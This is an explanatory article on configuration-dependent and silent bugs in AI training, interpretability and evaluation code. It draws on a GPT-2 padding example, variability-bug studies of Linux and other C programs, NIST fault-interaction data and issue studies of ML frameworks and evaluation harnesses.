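# Configuration-dependent failures in interpretability and safety evaluation code

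## How software settings can produce wrong results without warning

A configuration-dependent failure is an error that a program makes under some settings but not others. In AI research, such errors often cause no crash or warning, and the program finishes and prints a wrong number. They matter for AI safety in code that trains models, inspects their inner workings or tests their behavior.

Training code runs examples through a neural network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The code's settings include the batch size (how many examples go through at once), the precision with which the computer stores each number, and the dropout rate (the share of intermediate values set to zero at random during training). Hugging Face's *Glossary*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of open models, also describes several ways to divide the work among processors.

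Interpretability code reads or alters a network's activations, the intermediate values computed between input and output. The open-source library TransformerLens lets users choose the number format and the device that does the arithmetic. Its settings can also rewrite the weights before analysis. For example, `fold_ln` merges the constants of the network's normalization steps into neighboring weights. These rewrites preserve the model's predictions but change the coordinates in which a researcher reads the activations.

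Safety-evaluation code gives a model test tasks, such as requests it should refuse, and scores the answers. It often runs inside an evaluation harness, which *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a framework whose primary purpose is to orchestrate model evaluation. The harness loads the data, runs the model, computes the scores and reports them. Its settings typically include the prompt template (the standard wording around each task), the inference backend (the program that executes the model) and the judge, often another model, that scores the answers.

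### Options, configurations and interactions

An option is a setting that changes what a program does. A configuration is a choice of value for every option in a program, so a program with *n* on/off options has 2ⁿ configurations. An interaction is an effect that appears only when two or more options have particular values together.

*Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems* (Abal, Melo and colleagues, 2017) uses a sixteen-line program to show how a failure can depend on a combination of settings. A variable *x* starts at 1. The option INCR adds 1 to it, the option DECR subtracts 1, and the program then divides 2 by *x*. If DECR is on and INCR is off, *x* is 0 and the program crashes. In the other three combinations, *x* is 1 or 2 and the division works.

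The interaction degree of a failure is the smallest number of options that must have particular values for the failure to appear. In the division example it is two. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes another fault of degree two, which occurs only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. More formal work, such as *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (2022), describes an interaction by a partial configuration, which fixes some options and leaves the rest open. Low-degree faults are common among configurations, even when they are rare in use, because most options can take any value without preventing the fault. For example, a fault that depends on two of ten on/off options occurs whenever those two have the required values, however the other eight are set.

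A silent failure is a wrong result without a crash, warning or other error signal. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. A user trained a tiny model to 100% accuracy, saved it, immediately reloaded it and measured 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing on that data. Reloading had changed the weights without showing any message.

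That user noticed because the two accuracies should have been equal. A test's oracle is whatever decides whether the output is correct. A crash serves as an oracle without any extra work. When the program doesn't crash, a tester can compare two runs that should agree. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) does this by checking a fast method of generating text against a reference run, with the random choice of words switched off.

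### Bugs, misconfigurations and analysis choices

When a result changes with the settings, the cause may be a bug in the code, a wrong setting in correct code, or a legitimate choice about how to measure, and the remedy depends on which it is.

A variability bug is a defect that appears only in some configurations. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) documents one in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, when it runs on its MPS backend for Apple graphics chips. In the test, a sentiment classifier processed 2,048 tweets in a single batch, which was large enough for one step of the calculation to exceed the range of a 32-bit index. The first 1,365 outputs matched a reference run bit for bit, but the remaining 683 were wrong. Smaller batches gave correct results, so researchers can avoid the bug by reducing the batch size, but removing it requires a change to the code.

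A misconfiguration is a setting that differs from what its operators intended or believed, even though the code itself may be correct. Version 2 of TransformerLens rewrote a model's weights by default when loading it. The new loading method in version 3 does so only if the user asks, which the TransformerLens migration guide calls the biggest behavioral change. A researcher who updates only the loading line will read activations in a different coordinate system from the one the rest of the analysis assumes. The analysis would be wrong even if the library passed all its tests. Recording the settings actually in force and comparing them with those the study called for can help catch such errors.

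An analysis choice is a defensible setting that changes the reported result though nothing is broken. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, cite measurements by Pape and colleagues, who kept the weights, prompts, decoding parameters and hardware fixed and changed only the inference backend. Benchmark scores moved by several percentage points, and by 16.6 in the extreme case. There may be nothing to repair here. The remedy is to state the choice and, where the conclusion might hang on it, to repeat the measurement under the alternatives and report the spread. (A gap of 16.6 points could also conceal a bug in one of the backends, so the label is safe only after someone has looked.)

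The same setting can be a misconfiguration or an analysis choice, depending on what the researcher intended. For example, using unprocessed weights is a misconfiguration if the researcher believes they are processed, but an analysis choice if the researcher wanted them raw.

### A script with ten options

Suppose a researcher writes a script to collect activations from GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The script feeds in prompts and saves the activations at each prompt's last token (a word or piece of a word) for analysis. The script has ten on/off options, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations.

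| Option | Effect when on | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | Processes several prompts together | Off |
| Position correction | Numbers each prompt's tokens from its own first token | On |
| Reduced precision | Stores numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 | Off |
| GPU | Runs on a graphics processor | Off |
| Weight processing | Rewrites the weights before analysis | Off |
| Fast attention | Uses an optimized attention routine | Off |
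| Template | Puts standard wording around each prompt | Off |
| Start token | Adds a start-of-text marker | Off |
| Averaging | Averages over a prompt's tokens instead of reading the last | Off |
| Rescaling | Scales each activation vector to length one | Off |

The script's results are wrong when batching is on and position correction is off, and only then. The other eight options can each be on or off, so 2⁸ = 256 configurations fail, a quarter of the total.

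The script is invented, but GPT-2 users have encountered the fault. GPT-2 represents word order by adding to each token a learned vector specific to its position. A batch is a rectangular array, so the program has to add padding to shorter prompts. The script pads on the left so that every prompt ends in the last column. An attention mask marks the padding and keeps it out of the calculation for the real tokens.

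Take a prompt of five tokens and a prompt of three, and count each word as one token:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt | The | old | dog | slept | well |
| Shorter prompt | padding | padding | Cats | chase | mice |
| Shorter prompt's positions, uncorrected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shorter prompt's positions, corrected | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Without the correction, the program takes each token's position from its column. In general, as Kasa and colleagues write it, a prompt of *L* tokens in an array of *T* columns gets positions *T* − *L* to *T* − 1 instead of 0 to *L* − 1. Here, two padding tokens and three prompt tokens make *T* 5 and *L* 3. The same pattern appears in the forum thread *Batch generation with GPT2*, where the programmer who repaired GPT-2's text-generation routine explains the repair. If *e* is a token's own vector and *p* is the position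 vector, "Cats" enters the network as *e*(Cats) + *p*(2) instead of *e*(Cats) + *p*(0), and the difference carries into every later activation. The longer prompt has no padding, so it gets the correct positions.

The program still runs because GPT-2 has a position vector for every position from 0 to 1,023, so positions 2, 3 and 4 are valid, and the arrays all have the shapes that the code expects. According to Hugging Face, positions are an optional input, and the library creates them automatically if they are missing. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page advises padding on the right, which leaves every real token in its proper place, but padding on the left does not raise an error.

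The effect can be large. In *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, the forum user wangkuiyi gave GPT-2 "Hello, my dog is cute" and got a sensible continuation about a puppy. With four padding tokens on the left and a correct mask, the model repeated "hello" over and over. Anyone would notice that error in text, but the script in the example saves vectors of decimals, and nobody can tell by looking at them that they belong to shifted positions.

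Kasa and colleagues measured the same mechanism in text classifiers they had trained. In the two GPT-2 families, changing the padded width altered about one in five predicted labels. Numbering the real tokens from zero removed the effect, and returning to column-based positions restored it, which is good evidence that the position numbering was the cause. The rate may not be the same for activations from the original GPT-2. The fault also does not affect every model. No labels changed in left-padded Qwen3, whose rotary position scheme depends on the distance between tokens.

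The degree of this fault, meaning the number of settings that must have particular values to trigger it, is two only because the script fixes the model and the padding side. If both were options, the degree would be four.

A common way to test such a script is to start from the defaults and change one option at a time, which takes eleven runs. All eleven pass because none of them combines batching with the correction turned off. The run that turns batching on still has the correction, so the positions are right, and the run that turns the correction off has no batching and therefore no padding. The other eight changes touch neither option. If the correction had been off by default, the run that turns batching on would have tested the failing combination, but a careful author is unlikely to choose that default. Even that combination passes if the test prompts all have the same length, because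 they need no padding.

Abal and colleagues distinguish three places to make a repair. In this case, the researcher could change the code so that it always counts positions from the mask, make the correction run whenever batching is on, or have the script reject the combination of settings.

### Why such errors are hard to notice in AI research

Many of the bugs that Abal and colleagues collected were visible because they crashed the Linux kernel or triggered a compiler warning. An evaluation usually outputs a score on a continuous scale, averaged over many items. Zhao and colleagues point out that a fault in the infrastructure can then shift the score slightly, whereas in ordinary software it would make a test fail. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reports of silent errors in software that runs language models. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid while benchmark results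 got worse.

Averages can also hide corrupt outputs. In the batch of 2,048 tweets, a third of the outputs were corrupt, but accuracy fell by only about seven percentage points. The corrupt run got 266 tweets wrong that the reference run got right, but it also got 114 right that the reference run got wrong. The corrupt outputs all tended toward one class, and *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* notes that a data set consisting mostly of that class could hide the corruption.

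Finding a fault by comparing two runs is hard because correct runs differ too. Computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. When Kasa and colleagues changed only the shape of the batch at 32-bit precision, no label changed in 226,104 comparisons and probabilities moved by less than 0.00001. In a 16-bit format, the same kind of change moved a single prediction's probability by up to 56.7 percentage points. A tolerance wide enough to allow for 16-bit rounding may therefore hide a real fault. Some faults have much larger effects than rounding. In *Bug Report*, the user atbolsh described one in Google's Gemma 4 that shifted the model's raw scores by 40, compared with about 0.5 from rounding. It appeared only when the prompt included an image and the padded length was one above a multiple of 32, and the resulting text looked like ordinary random variation.

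The deeper difficulty is that nobody knows the right answer in advance. A programmer testing a payroll system can work out what an employee should earn, but a researcher measuring how strongly a model's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones is running the study to find that out. Suppose the harmful prompts in the data set are shorter than the harmless ones. In the failing configurations of the ten-option script, they get more padding and a larger shift, and a classifier trained on the activations could separate the two groups partly by the shift. The researcher would then see the high accuracy they hoped for and have little reason to check it.

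Tambon and colleagues observe that users who do notice something odd tend to suspect their own code before the framework. Researchers studying a model may also attribute an odd result to the model itself and publish it as a finding. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* that when a model wrongly treats padding as real input, both its activations and its rate of compliance with harmful requests can change. A laboratory that unknowingly made this mistake could report that the model was unsafe.

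## Bug studies of highly configurable software

Software engineers have studied configuration-dependent failures for decades, often in programs written in C. Many C programs apply their options at build time, when a tool called the preprocessor keeps or deletes marked sections of source code according to the chosen settings. The compiler then translates what remains, so a bug can exist in some of the resulting programs and not in others.

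### Bugs in Linux and three other programs

In *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski (2014) looked for configuration-dependent bugs in the core of the Linux operating system. It had more than ten thousand options, too many to test in combination, so they searched for bugs that had already been fixed. Programmers record each change to Linux as a commit, a set of edits with a message explaining them, and by April 2014 the project had over 400,000 commits. A search for those that mentioned options or edited option-dependent code left tens of thousands. A second search, for words such as "bug", "overflow" and "memory leak", narrowed these to between a few thousand and a few dozen, depending on the words. The researchers read the candidates by hand, worked out which settings triggered each failure and traced the program's path to the error. They stopped at 42 bugs,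 after several person-months of work.

In their 2017 extension, Abal and colleagues added one Linux bug and 55 from the Apache web server, the BusyBox collection of Unix utilities and the Marlin 3D printer firmware. The table shows how many options appear in each bug's triggering condition.

| Program | Options in program | Bugs | One option | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
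| Linux | 16,490 | 43 | 8 | 22 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Apache | 681 | 23 | 17 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BusyBox | 551 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Marlin | 821 | 14 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | | 98 | 41 | 35 | 17 | 1 | 4 |

More than half of the bugs, 57 of 98, involve at least two options. The option counts are slightly higher than the interaction degrees because some conditions list alternatives. For example, the four-option Linux bug is a memory leak. Any one of three options makes the program reserve memory, and a fourth, NUMA, stops the program from releasing it. A tester needs only NUMA and one of the other three to trigger the leak, so its degree is two. Counted this way, the conditions that Abal and colleagues list give 41 bugs of degree one, 42 of degree two, 11 of degree three and 4 of degree five.

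Only 8 of the 43 Linux bugs depend on a single option, compared with 33 of the 55 in the other programs. The difference might reflect the size of Linux or how the bugs were selected, since they were picked for variety and not at random. The totals are printed in gray type to discourage readers from treating them as rates.

Half of the bugs (49 of 98) appear only when at least one option is off. Linux developers often test a build with as many options on as possible, which can't reveal any of these 49 bugs. Nearly all of them need just one option off, which led to the proposal to switch options off one at a time. Twenty bugs need one option on and another off. Similarly, the GPT-2 padding fault needs batching on and position correction off.

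In 30 of the Linux bugs and seven of the BusyBox bugs, at least one of the options belonged to a different subsystem from the faulty code. Most Linux developers work on a single subsystem, so the person editing the code may not know the option exists. The 98 bugs involved 155 options, and 139 of those appeared in only one bug each, so there was no short list of dangerous options to watch.

An option may also affect code that doesn't mention it. When a network packet with a certain label arrives, Linux calls a function named `vlan_hwaccel_do_receive`, using the same line of code whether the option for virtual networks is on or off. The function processes the packet if the option is on, but if it is off, the build substitutes a function of the same name that is written to raise a fatal error.

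Few of these bugs were silent. A compiler would have reported 42 of the 98 under the right settings, but the programmers presumably never built the program with those settings. Abal and colleagues classified only seven bugs as unexpected program behavior. In one, BusyBox's web server labeled an uncompressed error page as compressed, but only when three options were on.

### A driver that crashed when an option was off

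One of the Linux bugs shows how an option can cause a failure by being absent. It occurred in the driver for the TWL4030, a chip that sends the processor interrupts, signals that a device needs attention. Three options matter. TWL4030_CORE includes the driver, IRQ_DOMAIN includes general code for managing interrupts, and OF_IRQ includes code for reading interrupt settings from a description of the hardware. Turning on the driver forced IRQ_DOMAIN on as well. With the driver on and OF_IRQ off, the failure unfolded as follows:

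1. Linux loaded the driver and called its start-up function, `twl_probe`.
2. The function used a record describing the chip's interrupts. One field, `ops`, should have held the memory address of a set of routines. C sets such a field to zero, or "null", until some line of code fills it in.
3. The line that filled in `ops` was inside the code for OF_IRQ, so the preprocessor had deleted it.
4. `twl_probe` passed the record to `irq_domain_add`, which belongs to the general interrupt code.
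5. That code tried to find a routine through `ops`. The address was null, and the attempt to use it was an error.

With OF_IRQ on, the line in step 3 would have stayed in the program and the address would have been valid. The bug therefore has degree two, although understanding it requires knowing about all three options. It also crosses subsystems, because the error occurs in the driver while IRQ_DOMAIN belongs to the core kernel.

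An earlier repair seems to have contributed. According to Abal and colleagues, a programmer had made the driver depend on IRQ_DOMAIN, apparently to fix a build error in another configuration. The final repair removed that dependency and made the missing line depend on IRQ_DOMAIN instead of OF_IRQ.

### Bug detectors run on sampled configurations

A collection of repaired bugs contains only bugs that someone has already noticed. In *An Empirical Study of Real-World Variability Bugs Detected by Variability-Oblivious Tools*, Mordahl, Oh and colleagues (2019) searched for new ones in three C programs: BusyBox, a similar collection called Toybox, and the small web server axTLS. Even axTLS, with 94 options, has about two trillion valid configurations. The researchers ran four ordinary bug detectors on 1,000 randomly chosen valid configurations of each program. Such detectors look for suspicious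 patterns in source code without running it, and they examine one configuration at a time.

The team merged warnings about the same line and called a warning configuration-dependent if it was missing from at least one sampled configuration. Of the 36,061 warnings they collected, 28,631 (almost 80%) were configuration-dependent.

That percentage is weak evidence about actual bugs. A single detector, CBMC, produced about 98% of the warnings, and the team checked none of CBMC's warnings by hand because there were too many. Most source files in Toybox and BusyBox are included in the program only if some option is on, so every warning in those files counts as configuration-dependent, even if the flagged line has nothing to do with any setting.

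The bugs the team confirmed are better evidence. The team checked a smaller set of warnings from the other three detectors and verified 77 bugs, 52 of them configuration-dependent. Forty of the 52 depended on one option and the other 12 on two or three. For 30 of the 40, the option took effect in the build instructions, which control whether whole files are included in the program. Many of these 30 were probably ordinary bugs in optional components and involved no interaction between settings.

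When the axTLS option BIGINT_SLIDING_WINDOW is off, the program allocates memory and uses it without checking that the allocation succeeded. When the option is on, the program runs a different function, which contains a copy of the faulty code. The two bugs can never appear in the same configuration, so a programmer who fixes one can easily miss the other.

Most types of configuration-dependent warning typically appeared in 400 to 600 of the 1,000 configurations, but some were much rarer. One Toybox warning required only one option, LSM_NONE, but appeared in just four configurations because Toybox allows that option only when many others are off. A fault with a low interaction degree can therefore still be rare when a program restricts which options can be combined.

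BusyBox's default configuration revealed only about a tenth of CBMC's warnings. For axTLS, a configuration with as few options enabled as possible produced 382 CBMC warnings that appeared in none of the 1,000 random configurations. Nobody checked whether these 382 warnings were real bugs, but they show that even a large random sample can miss extreme configurations.

### How many conditions recorded failures needed

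Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, asked more broadly how many conditions must hold at once for a program to fail. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analyzes 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for scientific data and compares the results with earlier counts for recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache server. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) includes two more data sets, one from network security and one from TCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed at most the stated number of conditions.

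| Data set | One condition | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

In every data set, a few conditions were enough to produce each failure. Testing every pair of values would have triggered 97% of the medical-device failures but only 53% of those in TCAS.

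A condition in these studies can be an input or a setting. For example, a router failure that occurs only with one protocol and above a certain traffic rate requires two conditions. Abal and colleagues counted only options, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The GPT-2 padding fault requires three conditions by NIST's method, because the prompts must also differ in length.

The data sets also differ in quality. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to classify. In some browser and server reports, it was unclear whether a condition was necessary or incidental. The researchers made conservative assumptions in those cases, so some of the highest counts may be too high. Researchers had planted the TCAS faults.

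Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that few failures need many conditions because few decisions in code test many variables. Of 7,685 conditional expressions from aircraft software, 74% tested a single variable and 99% tested four or fewer. This can only be part of the explanation, since failures in most of the data sets needed more conditions than those expressions tested. A program can also combine conditions through a chain of simple decisions, or through a calculation that uses several values.

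They also propose that testing removes the easy faults first and leaves those that need more conditions to trigger. The evidence is mixed. Network-security products already in use had few single-condition failures, which fits this proposal, but medical devices already in use had many. In the 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues found no clear difference between products in use and systems under development.

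NIST now calls the pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Our Research Program* puts the maximum at six variables "in thousands of failure reports". The 2010 publication includes 3,045 reports of one kind of security flaw, denial of service, which lets an attacker make a system unavailable. One condition was enough to trigger 93% of these flaws, and none needed more than three. These reports could make up much of NIST's total, so the size of that total is weaker evidence that the rule is based on varied software. NIST also says that testing combinations doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

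Some results fit the rule poorly. The 2004 paper describes tests of planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing all pairs of input values caught over 80% of the bugs that affected the plans' correctness or the search for a plan, but only about half of those in the planning engine and the interface. *Towards an Automated Unified Framework to Run Applications for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2019) also reports an application in which most configuration failures required a combination of more than two settings.

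The most direct challenge to earlier studies is *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), which measured how many deliberately inserted faults tests caught in train control software. Tests covering all pairs of values caught 52% on average, those covering all triples 57%, and those covering all sets of four 60%. The paper concludes that faults may involve more conditions than those studies suggested.

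The larger tests hardly raised the detection rate, which suggests that many of the missed faults depended on something the tests did not vary properly. If those faults had simply needed three or four conditions, the larger tests should have caught many more of them. The paper points to timing and the choice of continuous values, such as speeds. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues had warned that the method might work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. If this explanation is right, the train results do not contradict the rule about the number of conditions, but they show that a tester can cover every listed combination and still miss two faults in five.

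### What bug reports leave out

The collections of repaired bugs cannot show how common configuration-dependent failures are, because calculating a rate requires knowing how many configurations people used and how many bugs those configurations contained, including unreported ones. In *Feature Interaction Faults Revisited* (2011), Garvin and Cohen noted that the prevalence of real interaction faults was unknown. Later, larger collections have added examples but still don't measure prevalence.

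Faults that need many settings are also less likely to get into a collection. Suppose twenty users each try one configuration at random, with every option equally likely to be on or off. A fault that needs *k* particular settings appears in 2⁻ᵏ of configurations, so the chance that all twenty users miss it is (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)²⁰. This chance is 0.3% for *k* = 2, 53% for *k* = 5 and 92% for *k* = 8. Many real users stay near the defaults, which makes them even less likely to meet faults that need several unusual settings.

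A user who does meet such a fault may be unable to explain it. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* (Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues, 2016) suggests that a class of complex bugs that programmers find hard to reproduce involves more interacting conditions than simple bugs do. If a report says only "sometimes fails", researchers can't tell how many conditions the failure needs, so they have to leave it out. In the medical data, for example, only three of the 109 classified recalls involved failures that needed more than two conditions, but the 233 unclassified recalls could include many more.

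The researchers' methods also favor simple bugs. Abal and colleagues gave low priority to complicated commits and dropped bugs when they couldn't reconstruct the path to the error. Their keyword search relied on programmers to mention options, but programmers may not know that options are involved. For example, the main file of one Bluetooth driver has no visible option-dependent code, but once the preprocessor inserts everything the file refers to, it contains thousands of conditional sections that depend on roughly 400 options.

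Even for a known bug, the number of options involved depends on judgment. The 2014 paper reports 30 Linux bugs that involve two or more options, and the 2017 paper reports 35, although the Linux collection had grown by only one bug.

Silent failures are the largest gap in these studies for AI research. A bug is repaired only after someone recognizes a symptom, so studies of repaired bugs miss the silent ones. The detectors that Mordahl and colleagues ran don't need a symptom, but they look for known patterns such as unchecked memory requests. They aren't designed to flag a program that subtracts the wrong number from a token's position.

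### From C options to Python settings

Abal and colleagues limit their findings to programs that use a preprocessor. Mordahl and colleagues also studied only build-time options, though they note that run-time options can cause variability bugs too. Most AI research code is written in Python and gets its options at run time, so the percentages from C programs are a poor guide to it. Issue reports from machine-learning software are more relevant evidence.

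Python code is likely to have different kinds of errors. Many of the C bugs were missing functions, mismatched types or unused code, which a compiler reports before the program runs. Python checks for most of these only when it reaches the relevant line. It also manages memory automatically, which removes many of the memory errors in the C collections, although the numerical libraries underneath are often written in C++ and have their own build options.

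A larger difference is that many settings in AI code are numbers, while most of the C options are on or off. A fault of degree one in the C code therefore usually affects a large share of configurations. The Gemma 4 fault mentioned earlier depended on the padded length being one above a multiple of 32. Only one length in 32 meets that condition, and a tester who tried 64, 128 and 256 would miss it. The usual approach to numerical settings, as Kuhn and colleagues describe it, is to divide the values into groups and assume that the program treats all values in a group alike. A researcher would have to suspect that multiples of 32 matter before choosing groups that could expose the Gemma fault.

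Some evidence suggests that interactions have a similar structure in other languages. *iGen* (2019) describes a tool that infers interactions between options by running a program's tests under different configurations, and applies it to programs in five languages, with up to 238,000 lines of code. Interactions that require several settings together were much more common than those that accept any of several alternatives. But the study covered only some of each program's options, and the tool misses interactions that don't fit its expected forms. The interactions it finds affect how a program runs, but they aren't necessarily faults.

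The mechanism behind the driver bug can also occur in Python. Turning off OF_IRQ removed a step that other code relied on, just as turning off position correction does in the GPT-2 script. The missing step left the driver with an invalid address, and the program failed as soon as it tried to use it. The GPT-2 script instead gets position numbers that are wrong but valid, so it keeps running and saves its results.

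## Issue reports from machine-learning frameworks and evaluation harnesses

Developers of open-source AI software usually keep their code on GitHub, where anyone can file an "issue" to report a bug, request a feature or ask a question. Several research teams have sorted thousands of these issues by symptom and cause.

### Silent bugs in Keras

Tambon and colleagues published an early study of silent bugs in 2021. Three reviewers independently read 1,168 closed issues labeled as bugs in Keras, the interface many people use for TensorFlow. They kept a bug only if TensorFlow's developers had confirmed and fixed it, someone could reproduce it, and it didn't make the program crash, hang or fail. Seventy-seven bugs (6.6% of the issues) met these criteria, and the team sorted them by their effect on the user's program.

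| Effect | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 |
| Wrong displayed message | 15 |
| Model changed by saving or reloading | 10 |
| Wrong output shape | 6 |
| Slow running or high memory use | 4 |
| Wrong model structure | 3 |

The team also graded each bug's impact from 1 to 4. Level 1 bugs affect only the display, and level 2 bugs affect the information users see about the model. Level 3 bugs change how the model works but have little effect on its output, while level 4 bugs change the results. The collection therefore includes bugs that would not give a researcher wrong results, such as a level 1 bug that flooded the screen with equals signs.

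Some of the 77 bugs depended on a setting. In one, Keras averaged the loss, a measure of the model's error, over batches without accounting for their different sizes. With three examples and a batch size of two, the first batch has two examples and the second has one. If their average losses are 10 and 9, Keras would report (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5, but the correct average is (2 × 10 + 1 × 9)/3 ≈ 9.67. The bug appeared only when the batch size did not divide the number of examples evenly. Tambon and colleagues rated it level 2 because it did not affect training, but an evaluation that reports this loss could give a wrong result.

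Another bug involved the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. A user stored the rate in a variable, intending to change it during training, and passed the variable to the training routine. One step at a rate of 0.1 moved a weight from 1.0 to 0.9. The user then set the variable to 0, which should have frozen the weight, but the routine kept using 0.1, and the next two steps moved the weight to 0.8 and 0.7. Tambon and colleagues concede that this could be called the user's mistake, since Keras has a separate tool for changing the rate. They counted it as a bug because Keras gave no warning and its documentation did not forbid what the user did.

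In a survey of 103 TensorFlow users, 72.8% considered silent bugs a bigger problem than bugs with obvious symptoms. For each of the seven kinds of silent bug, between 28% and 55% of respondents said they had encountered it. These figures may be too low. One respondent wrote about wrong parameter settings, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway".

### Silent bugs in newer AI software

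More recent studies cover the software that trains and runs language models. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 929 bugs in five programs that run trained models. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) covers 409 bugs in software for building agents, programs that let a language model carry out tasks with tools. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies `torch.compile`, an optional PyTorch feature that translates a model into faster code.

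The share of silent bugs varies widely with what the researchers counted:

| Study | Reports | Symptoms included | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tambon and colleagues | 1,168 Keras issues | Any confirmed bug that didn't stop the program | 7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 929 inference-engine bugs | Unexpected output or undetected internal error | 14% |
| *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* | 409 agent-framework bugs | Unexpected output or ignored setting | 13% |
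| Li and colleagues | 1,582 issues about compiler bugs | Wrong output | 16% |
| Li and colleagues | 138 high-priority compiler issues | Wrong output | 41% |

The last two rows concern the same compiler. PyTorch's developers assign the high-priority label, so the difference suggests that they take wrong outputs more seriously than most other bugs. The comparison is rough because the two samples cover different periods.

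Many bugs in the table were easy to see. Liu and colleagues labeled only 12 bugs "silent error", such as a conversion tool that wrote a faulty model file without a warning. Most of the 14% comes from "unexpected output". In 102 of those cases the problem was in the generated text, and in 85 of them the text was garbled, meaningless, repetitive or the wrong length. Finding the other 17 required comparing two runs that should have agreed.

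Silent errors were more prominent among bugs in how agent software handles a model's behavior. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) found 108 silent errors, more than any other symptom. An agent could stop early and still produce a fluent answer, so the user had to read the chat history and inspect the files to learn that the task was unfinished.

All the compiler bugs that Li and colleagues studied depend on the configuration, because compilation is optional. The uncompiled model provides an oracle, since its output should match the compiled model's. Some bugs need a second unusual setting. For example, the compiler mishandled the `diag_embed` operation when one of its arguments was negative. Others appear only after repeated use. One compiled model should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on six successive calls but returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, so a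 test that called it once would have passed.

### Bugs tied to particular settings

Liu and colleagues attributed 23% of causes to configuration. The largest group, "misconfiguration", has 105 cases. The team had excluded users' mistakes, so in most of these cases an engine mishandled a setting or combination of settings. Most configuration problems were easy to notice because they caused crashes (153 cases), but 30 caused unexpected output or silent errors. In one of those 30, a user converted a model at one numerical precision and ran it in an engine set to another, and the engine generated incorrect text.

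*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) covers 308 bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI that developers fixed by changing the code. Configuration errors were among the four most common causes. These were bad values in the frameworks' own code and scripts, such as a communication buffer set to 12T that developers later reduced to 12 MB.

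*A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) excluded issues that led to a code change. Most of the 849 remaining issues concern how people used the frameworks. Wrong system or tool settings were the most common cause of issues during training and evaluation, at 25.5%. Many of the symptoms were obvious, such as failed launches and exhausted memory. Wrong settings that only slightly changed the trained model are probably missing from both collections.

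*Ekka* covers 70 silent errors from the inference engines vLLM and SGLang. Developers switched settings to help find the cause in over 60% of them. This shows that developers thought the failures might depend on those settings, but not that they did. One error lowered the Gemma 3 model's accuracy on a standard benchmark by nearly 30%. Developers misdiagnosed it for months before tracing it to how vLLM handled attention.

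### Problems reported in evaluation harnesses

Zhao and colleagues conducted the largest study of evaluation software, examining 57 harnesses from a curated list and GitHub searches. Each harness had at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks) and recent activity. From 19,638 issues filed up to January 6, 2026, the researchers kept the 16,560 that affected evaluation runs.

They divided an evaluation into five stages:

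1. Provisioning: installing the software and setting up access to models and data.
2. Specification: choosing the model, the test data and the reference answers or judge.
3. Execution: running the model on the tasks.
4. Assessment: scoring the outputs and combining the scores.
5. Reporting: presenting the results.

Specification accounted for 41.4% of the issues. Many came from connecting the harness to outside models and data sets, for example when a provider changed its interface or a data set moved.

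The team assigned each issue one main cause. About 1.3% fitted none of the ten categories.

| Cause | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| Missing feature | 24.3% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 20.3% |
| Missing or weak validation | 17.2% |
| Scoring or other algorithmic error | 8.3% |
| Change or outage in outside software | 7.6% |
| Configuration error | 7.0% |
| Incompatible computer or software environment | 5.2% |
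| Restrictive overall design | 3.3% |
| Mismatch between connected components | 3.0% |
| Mishandled memory or other resources | 2.9% |

Many of these issues are missing features or documentation problems, not bugs. Excluding them raises the share of scoring errors from 8.3% to about 15%.

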